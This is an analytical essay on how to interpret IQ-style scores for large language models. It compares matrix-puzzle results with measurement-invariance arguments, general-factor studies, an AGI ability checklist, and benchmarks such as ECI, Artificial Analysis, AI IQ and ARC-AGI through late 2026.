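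One missed riddle is weak evidence against the results of five subtests, and intelligent people miss riddles too. Lott's results from a year later are stronger evidence. GPT-4, which was at least as capable as the ChatGPT that Roivainen tested, scored 85 on the verbal descriptions of the Mensa Norway puzzles. At a correlation of 0.5 between verbal and matrix scores, people with a verbal IQ of 155 would average about 128 on matrix puzzles, and fewer than one in 1,000 of them would score as low as 85. Later models have closed that gap, but it shows that a model can have a mix of strengths and weaknesses that is very rare in people.

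### Measurement invariance

A good test has to be both reliable and valid. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) defines reliability as the consistency and precision of the scores, and validity as whether the test measures what its makers intended. A bathroom scale can be reliable and still be useless for measuring height. Averaging seven attempts makes TrackingAI's scores more reliable but not more valid. Improving their validity would take a trial with a sample of AI models.

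To compare two groups, a test also needs measurement invariance, meaning it measures the same thing in the same way in both. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue against interpreting an AI system's results on human tests as human traits until researchers have checked this condition. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

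For a puzzle that is either right or wrong, their formal definition comes to this:

**chance of solving the puzzle, given ability and group = chance of solving it, given ability alone**

For an IQ score to mean the same thing for both, a person and a model with the same ability should have the same chance of solving each puzzle, not just the same total score.

Suppose a test has only two kinds of puzzle, one about turning shapes and one about counting them. A person solves 90% of the turning puzzles and 50% of the counting puzzles. For a model, these percentages are reversed. The table shows their expected scores on three versions of a 35-puzzle test, calculated with TrackingAI's scoring formula.

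| Puzzles in the test | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Half turning, half counting | 120 | 120 |
| 30 turning, 5 counting | 135 | 105 |
| 5 turning, 30 counting | 105 | 135 |

The two seem equally intelligent on the first version but are 30 points apart on the others, although neither has changed. Without measurement invariance, a model's IQ depends on the mix of puzzles that the test's author happened to choose for people.

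Sühr and colleagues' main example comes from personality tests and applies only partly to IQ. Many personality questionnaires reverse some of their statements, so a model that gives the same answer every time can score near the middle of the scale, close to the human average. But a model can't get 33 of 35 matrix puzzles right by always choosing the same letter. A score of 145 is therefore evidence of some real ability, or at least of memorized answers, though it is unclear which ability that is and what other abilities come with it.

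Results from other human tests give reason for caution. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), researchers got different orders when they ranked language models by their answers to human questionnaires and by their behavior on related tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Sühr and colleagues mention the bar exam, which language models have taken with much publicity. A judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up. People who pass the bar exam seldom invent precedents, so the exam doesn't need to test for this.

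### What makes a matrix puzzle hard

The best evidence on matrix puzzles comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), which tested ten models on 140 matrix puzzles shown as images and 200 others made of letters and strings of characters. People had averaged 81% on the image puzzles in earlier research, but nine volunteers averaged only 43% on the text puzzles. The models did better on text than on images, and the best matched or beat the volunteers on text.

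The two sets contained different puzzles, but if the text set were simply harder, the models should have found it harder too. Some feature of the puzzles evidently makes them harder for people and easier for models, or the other way round, as happens when a test lacks measurement invariance. Nine volunteers are too few to measure the difference precisely.

Haznitrama and colleagues also gave the text puzzles in two formats. One offered eight options, and the other offered none, so the test-taker had to write out the missing item.

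| Test-taker | Right answers with options | Right answers without options |
|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69% | 55.5% |

The format made almost no difference to the volunteers' average, but it changed the order of the models. Grok 4 Fast was 15 percentage points ahead of GPT-5 with answer options and five points behind without them. A model's score can therefore depend heavily on a feature of the test that barely affects people's average score, although the table doesn't compare developers fairly because the Grok and Claude models ran with reasoning switched off. TrackingAI's puzzles all come with six options, and its ranking might be different if the models had to describe the missing figure.

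The mistakes were also distinctive. Some models described features that were not in the puzzle. Others missed a simple rule, such as joining two strings together, and produced elaborate ideas about symmetry instead.

### Do language models have a general factor?

If models that do well on one test also do well on others, a puzzle score could still be a useful summary of a model, even if the model got it in a different way than a person would. Ilić and Gignac tested for this pattern. Their study first appeared in 2023, and the 2024 version uses test results downloaded in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models and removed near-copies until 591 remained.

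The 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialized knowledge. In one question, the test-taker reads about a woman with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, then picks the most plausible of four continuations.

| | People | 591 language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between tests | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Variance due to the general factor | 40% to 50% | 66% |

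By these figures, the general factor is stronger in language models than in people. Part of the difference comes from the tests. Half had 300 questions or more, which makes the scores very precise, and models do not get tired. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people. The tests were also less varied than a full IQ test, since none involved space or shapes.

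The study's most important limitation here is that it included no matrix puzzles, so it can't show how well a matrix score would predict a model's other results. Haznitrama and colleagues came closer to testing this. They found a general factor in 156 models across ten benchmarks, and their own three tests, including matrix puzzles, correlated positively with standard benchmarks while also measuring something separate from them.

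Even with better tests, correlations across models would compare the models only with one another. If every model gained 30 points on a vocabulary test, the correlations would stay the same, but each model's position relative to people would change. A general factor among models could justify saying that a model with a high puzzle score is probably better than other models at other things, but not that it ranks among the top 0.135% of people.

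Ilić and Gignac named the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning skills that a model has acquired through training on similar material.

### Size and age

In a group of children aged 4 to 16, those with bigger feet know more words because they are usually older. Among ten-year-olds, the correlation would mostly disappear.

Samples of language models have the same problem. They range from small models that do badly on nearly everything to large ones that do well. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values), which is the usual measure of model size.

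In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) concludes that the general factor in language models' test scores is best explained as a stand-in for model size. This Oxford master's thesis uses results from 4,395 models on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared.

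The thesis's figures support a weaker conclusion. After Kearns adjusted for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the level found in people. The large factor split into smaller ones in Kearns's preferred statistical model, which includes size. But it split almost the same way in a version without size, which differed from the standard analysis only in allowing scores to level off near the top and bottom of the scale. Size therefore explains some of the general factor but probably not all of it. The rest could come from other advantages that large, recent models share, such as more or better training data.

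The factor can still be meaningful if it is linked to model size, because larger models may be more able across the board, just as older children know more. But because of this link, predictions may be much weaker than the figures for the whole sample suggest when the models being compared are all large and recent.

Krakauer's results give some support to that. He compared models within four periods, using the same four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The last column gives the share of the variance that a single dimension could explain.

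| Period | Models | Average correlation | Largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The drop in the last period coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which improved more at difficult mathematics than at recalling facts. But four models are far too few to establish a trend, as Krakauer acknowledges. Three dimensions can always account for every difference among four models, so the largest would account for at least 33% of the variation even if the tests had nothing in common.

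The leaders of the April ranking were all recent models that reason before they answer, and they scored within a few points of each other. If the decline is real, a four-point lead on matrix puzzles among models this similar would be a poor guide to which one is better at anything else.

### Ten abilities in place of one

Another approach is to test many abilities separately. It draws on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities with the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and many narrow ones at the bottom.

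*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten broad abilities out of 10 points each, for a maximum total of 100%. Each ability is divided into narrower skills with sample tasks, such as rotating a shape in the mind, judging whether two words rhyme or recalling the topic of yesterday's conversation. Evaluators use the best tests available at the time, rather than a fixed set of questions, to judge whether a system can do each kind of task.

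| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

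Matrix puzzles belong under on-the-spot reasoning, in a part called induction that is worth 4 of the 100 points, so a model could solve every matrix puzzle and still have a very low overall score. GPT-5 got 2 of those 4 points.

GPT-5's zero for storing memories is the most important figure in the table. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but could not learn something one day and remember it the next, which almost any person can do. No matrix test would reveal this gap, and the total score can hide it too. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

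The total also depends on the weight given to each ability. Doubling the weights of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 66% and GPT-4's from 27% to 35%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable.

Measurement invariance is a problem here too, because the ten abilities come from research on people. Ilić and Gignac expected their 12 tests to fall into four groups taken from the same theory, but the models' results did not divide that way. Kearns argues that researchers cannot transfer the whole theory to language models without distorting it.

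The objection is less damaging to a checklist than to an IQ score. Whether a system can do what an educated adult can do is a fair question even if its abilities are organized quite differently. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* makes a similar distinction. A score that only describes performance needs little more than sound sampling and marking, while one that predicts performance needs checking against new cases of the kind it is supposed to predict. People use IQ scores to make predictions, so those scores need the second kind of evidence.

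Hendrycks and colleagues scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is not an estimate for the April 2026 leaders. The 4 points for visual processing predate most of the rise in TrackingAI's vision scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts the framework's fixed list of abilities as a strength, since a system cannot pass by excelling at a favorable few. But it finds the framework's definition unclear on whether a system that performs only when prompted should qualify.

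### The case for IQ figures

IQ figures are easy to grasp because most readers know that 100 is average and 145 is very high. A score of 57% on ten abilities takes several paragraphs to explain.

TrackingAI has also used the same 35 puzzles since March 2024. Krakauer points out that AI benchmarks reach their limits and are replaced within months, which makes it hard to follow progress over several years. Results on the Mensa Norway test ranged from models that were guessing to models that made no mistakes.

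Finally, the puzzles require little knowledge. ChatGPT's 155 came largely from questions about words and facts, where training on vast amounts of text is an advantage. That training helps much less with a grid of circles and triangles, unless the model has already seen the answers.

Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can be good at ranking AI systems even when the exact scores mean little. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image recognition tests with new pictures, the systems' accuracy changed but their order stayed the same. TrackingAI's four text entries from April 2025 also kept their order on the private puzzles. But Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are only dependable among systems trained on the same data. That condition doesn't hold for models from competing developers, and certainly not for a model and a person.

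Most of these advantages come from the puzzles and would remain without the conversion to IQ. TrackingAI could report that a model solved 33 of 35 puzzles, on a test where the average person solves about 18 in 25 minutes. Readers would still have a simple figure, a human comparison and a record going back to 2024. They would lose only the claim that the model ranks with the top one in 741 people, which nobody has tested.

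## Do other tests agree with this ranking?

Other tests from spring 2026 support GPT-5.4 Pro's place at the top of the ranking, but not Grok-4.20's. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-5.4 Pro had the highest score of any model then available. It also beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult grid puzzles. Grok-4.20 scored lower than GPT-5.4 and Gemini on all three other measures below that include it.

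| Measure | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrackingAI, public test | 145 | n/a | 141 | just behind Gemini | 145 |
| Artificial Analysis index | n/a | 57 | 57 | 52 | 48 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 158.6 | 156.5 | 154.6 | 152.6 | 152.1 |
| AI IQ | n/a | about 131 | about 131 | n/a | n/a |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 83.3% | 76.1% | 76.5% | 42.5% | n/a |
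| ARC-AGI-3 | n/a | 0.20% | 0.40% | n/a | 0.10% |

Standard GPT-5.4 has its own column because several comparisons used it instead of the Pro version.

### Grok-4.20 on the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its results in its Intelligence Index. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported that Grok-4.20 scored 48 with reasoning switched on, six points above Grok 4 but nine below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 52 and placed it ahead of Grok-4.20 but behind Claude Opus 4.6. Grok-4.20, joint first in TrackingAI's ranking, was therefore fifth at best on this index.

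The index covers much more than puzzles. Version 4.0 gives equal weight to programming, scientific reasoning, general ability and work as an agent, meaning many-step tasks done with tools. It also leaves more room at the top of the scale to separate strong models. The Decoder reported that the highest score fell from 73 to 50 with the new version, while TrackingAI's leaders were two puzzles short of a perfect score.

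Artificial Analysis may have tested a different version of Grok from TrackingAI. The 48 is for a beta version, and xAI released an update on 7 April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.20 0309 v2*. TrackingAI also used the app's Expert Mode, which may be stronger than the reasoning setting Artificial Analysis used. But the 57 for GPT-5.4 is for the standard model, so it doesn't reflect OpenAI's strongest setting either.

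Grok-4.20 did set a record on another Artificial Analysis test, which measures how often a model makes up an answer when it doesn't know the right one. Grok-4.20 made one up about one time in five, less often than any other model tested. The Mensa Norway test can't measure this because it doesn't penalize wrong answers.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares models that have taken different benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, so a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same result on an easy one. In simplified form, the calculation assumes that:

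**expected score on a benchmark = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))**

Here *s* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method treats ability as a single quantity, much like the general factor, so it can hide that a model is good at mathematics but poor at something else.

The ECI has no human average or norm group, so GPT-5.4 Pro's ECI of 158.55 doesn't put it level with the one person in about 21,000 who has an IQ that high. The scale appears to be set by fixing two models' scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, because these are the only entries in Epoch AI's table without a margin of error. Fixing them at 30 and 50 instead would lower every score by 100 points and leave the gaps between models the same. GPT-4's first version has an ECI of 126, but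 GPT-4 scored 85 in Lott's first test with verbal descriptions.

In Epoch's data from 1 September 2026, ten models released by 8 April score higher than Grok-4.20. Four of them are within Grok's margin of error (149.3 to 154.1). GPT-5.4 Pro has a range of 156.1 to 161.2, entirely above Grok's, which is good reason to think that GPT-5.4 Pro was the more capable model overall. Gemini's range overlaps with Grok's, so the order of those two is less certain.

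The two TrackingAI leaders are 6.5 points apart on this scale. The best ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Grok-4.20 was five to six months behind GPT-5.4 Pro. The best score had already passed Grok's 152.1 in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

Expert Mode could account for some of that gap. OpenAI's Pro setting adds about two points to the ECI of both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If Expert Mode added as much, Grok-4.20 would reach about 154, close to Gemini but still more than four points behind GPT-5.4 Pro.

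The scores also change as Epoch revises its data. An earlier table put Muse Spark at 154.6, half a point behind Gemini. By September the gap was two points, although the entries were for the same models.

### AI IQ

AI IQ, Ryan Shea's site, does present its figures as IQs. In May 2026 it used 12 benchmarks in four groups:

| Group | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 |
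| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, FrontierMath Tier 4, AIME, ProofBench |
| Programming | Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Verified, SciCode |
| Academic knowledge and reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, GPQA Diamond |

Each group produces an IQ estimate, and the overall figure is their average:

**IQ = (abstract + mathematics + programming + academic) ÷ 4**

A model with estimates of 140, 136, 128 and 120 would get 131.

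Turning a benchmark result into an IQ is the difficult step, and Shea does it with curves he sets by hand. He might decide, for example, that solving half of a benchmark corresponds to an IQ of 120 and solving 80% to 135. Easier benchmarks, and those whose questions may have leaked into training data, have lower maximum IQs. A model needs results in at least two groups, and gaps in its results lower its estimate.

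According to VentureBeat, GPT-5.5 had the highest AI IQ score in mid-May, at about 136. Claude Opus 4.7 followed at about 132, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 131, and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 129. The article gives no AI IQ score for Grok-4.20, so it neither supports nor contradicts Grok's place in TrackingAI's ranking. It gives GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about the same score, as the Artificial Analysis index does.

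Small choices in the curves could change this order. Each group counts for a quarter of the total, so a curve that gives a model four points too many in one group raises its overall IQ by one point, which is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini. Shea makes a similar adjustment by hand in the site's separate score for emotional intelligence. He takes 200 points off the results of Anthropic's models on one test before converting them, because an Anthropic model marks that test.

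Critics complained that nobody can check the curves, because the site shows their shapes but doesn't publish the exact conversions or underlying data. Others objected to averaging such uneven abilities. One commentator quoted by VentureBeat pointed out that GPT-5.5 had reached the limit of a well-known knowledge test but still failed half the time on ClockBench, which tests whether models can read clocks.

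A more basic problem is that AI IQ has no norm group. Mensa Norway's scale at least relates scores to people who solve the same puzzles, while AI IQ's depends on Shea's judgment of how hard each benchmark is. On his scale, the best models rose from about 75 in October 2023 to about 135 in early 2026. TrackingAI's scores rose at a similar pace, but this agreement is weak support for either scale because Shea chose the curves that produce his figures.

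AI IQ, the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index use some of the same benchmarks, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent tests would be.

### ARC-AGI, the closest relative

A model could be excellent at matrix puzzles and only fairly good at programming, so a low rank on a broad index doesn't disprove Grok-4.20's 145. ARC-AGI is a better check because it also requires finding a visual rule. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in 2019.

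Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, one before and one after a change. The test-taker works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Real grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, but a single row is enough for an invented example:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Example 1** | 🟦⬜⬜🟥⬜ | 🟦🟦🟦🟥⬜ |
| **Example 2** | ⬜🟩⬜⬜🟥 | ⬜🟩🟩🟩🟥 |
| **Test** | ⬜🟨⬜⬜⬜🟥⬜ | ? |

The colored square spreads to the right until it meets the red one, so the answer is ⬜🟨🟨🟨🟨🟥⬜.

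There are no answer options. A blind guess at a Mensa Norway puzzle is right one time in six, while seven squares with ten possible colors each can be filled in ten million ways. This may matter for Grok in particular, since Haznitrama and colleagues found that Grok 4 Fast lost its lead over GPT-5 when they removed the options.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format but combines more rules. In the example above, a square in the corner might determine whether the color spreads left or right. People need about 30 seconds on average for a task from the first version and about 300 for one from the second, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Mensa Norway's time limit allows 43 seconds per puzzle, so its puzzles are probably closer in difficulty to the first version.

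Aigazine, citing ARC Prize, reported ARC-AGI-2 scores of 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 74.0% for standard GPT-5.4. VentureBeat's report on the Muse Spark launch put GPT-5.4 slightly higher, at 76.1%, and listed 76.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42.5% for Muse Spark.

Muse Spark was just behind Gemini in TrackingAI's Mensa Norway ranking but 34 percentage points behind on ARC-AGI-2. Models that rank close together on the Mensa test can therefore differ widely on a harder one. When two models solve nearly all the puzzles on an easy test, the few left are little help in predicting how the models would do on harder puzzles.

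ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores from June to November 2026, shows the same effect with later models. In July, Grok 4.5 scored 87.2% on the first version, about ten points behind GPT-5.6's 97.5%. On the second version, it scored 52.6%, about 40 points behind GPT-5.6's 92.5%.

Grok 4.5's 52.6% is also the best available clue to how Grok-4.20 would have done. To match GPT-5.4 and Gemini, Grok-4.20 would have needed to beat Grok 4.5 by more than 20 points. A gap that large is unlikely to be luck, because ARC Prize's leaderboard set has 120 tasks (ARC Prize, 2025), which gives a standard error of four or five points for a score near 50%. A newer Grok is not always better at these puzzles, since Grok 4.6 scored 67.1% in August and Grok 4.7 scored 61.4% in September. Still, Grok-4.20 was probably well behind both GPT-5.4 and Gemini on the harder puzzles.

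Contamination complicates this comparison too. ARC-AGI tasks reach a model as grids of numbers, each standing for a color. ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Those matches are correct, although the instructions mentioned neither the color code nor ARC-AGI. The model's training data must have contained a good deal of ARC material.

ARC Prize keeps its scoring tasks private, but a developer can still train a model on large numbers of similar ones. ARC Prize believes this has happened, by accident or on purpose. Some of OpenAI and Google's lead on ARC-AGI-2 may therefore come from more training on this kind of puzzle.

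### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. It has to try things, notice what changes, work out how to win and then do so in as few moves as possible. For each completed level:

**level score = (moves a typical successful person needs ÷ moves the model needs)²**

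If a person needs 10 moves, a model that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones, and a cap keeps the reward for using fewer moves than the person small.

All the leading models failed when the test came out. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok-4.20 0.10%. Grok came last again, but this order is almost meaningless. In a five-level game, the easy opening level is worth one-fifteenth of the game's score, so completing it as efficiently as a person in one of the 55 games adds about 0.12% to the total. Claude's score is equivalent to about four such levels and Grok's to less than one, and even random moves sometimes complete an opening level.

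ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily do so. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept those that at least two completed. Still, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 could barely start games that members of the public finished without training, even though GPT-5.4 Pro and Grok-4.20 had matched the highest score a person can get on the Mensa Norway test.

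This gap closed within months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The table lists ARC Prize's scores for some later models.

| Model | Date of result (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Grok 4.5 | 16 July | 87.2% | 52.6% | 0.32% |
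| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on how ARC Prize ran the test. Its best score was 62.7% with the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. The 62.7% is the fairer score to compare with those from March, when models could also carry forward only what they had written in their replies. It is still more than 100 times the best March score.

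In one run with the second setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human figure on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It tracked each game in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they behaved and which moves to make next.

### What a perfect puzzle score leaves out

GPT-6 Astra has a perfect score on the Mensa Norway test and a nearly perfect one on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize doesn't consider the model an artificial general intelligence, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and clear endings that much of the real world lacks.

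The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often a model's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. According to a table in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra managed this on about 21% of projects and Claude Fable 5.2 on 41.3%. The best agent of October 2025 managed 2.5%, so models are improving quickly here too, but both newer models still fell short on most projects.

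Results also depend on the kind of work. OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83% of comparisons on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. Those tasks come with clear instructions, while a freelance project can involve many files, a long series of decisions and requirements the client hasn't stated.

Long projects are hard partly because mistakes add up. The April leaders got about 94.3% of their puzzle answers right. A model that got each step of a 20-step project right at that rate would finish without a mistake only about 31% of the time (0.943²⁰ ≈ 0.31). This is only an illustration, since a model can find and fix some of its mistakes, but it shows how a success rate high enough for an IQ score of 145 on short puzzles can be too low for longer work.

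Kelly and colleagues (2026) studied reliability more directly in *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's test of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions. The test uses only questions that some model had already got wrong, so models are probably more reliable on typical easy questions.

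TrackingAI's averages can't show this kind of unreliability. A model with a 94.3% chance of solving each puzzle would score 145, but it would solve only about 23 of the 35 puzzles in all seven attempts (35 × 0.943⁷ ≈ 23).

A perfect score on the picture version also doesn't mean a model sees as well as a person. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, and longer reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text questions.
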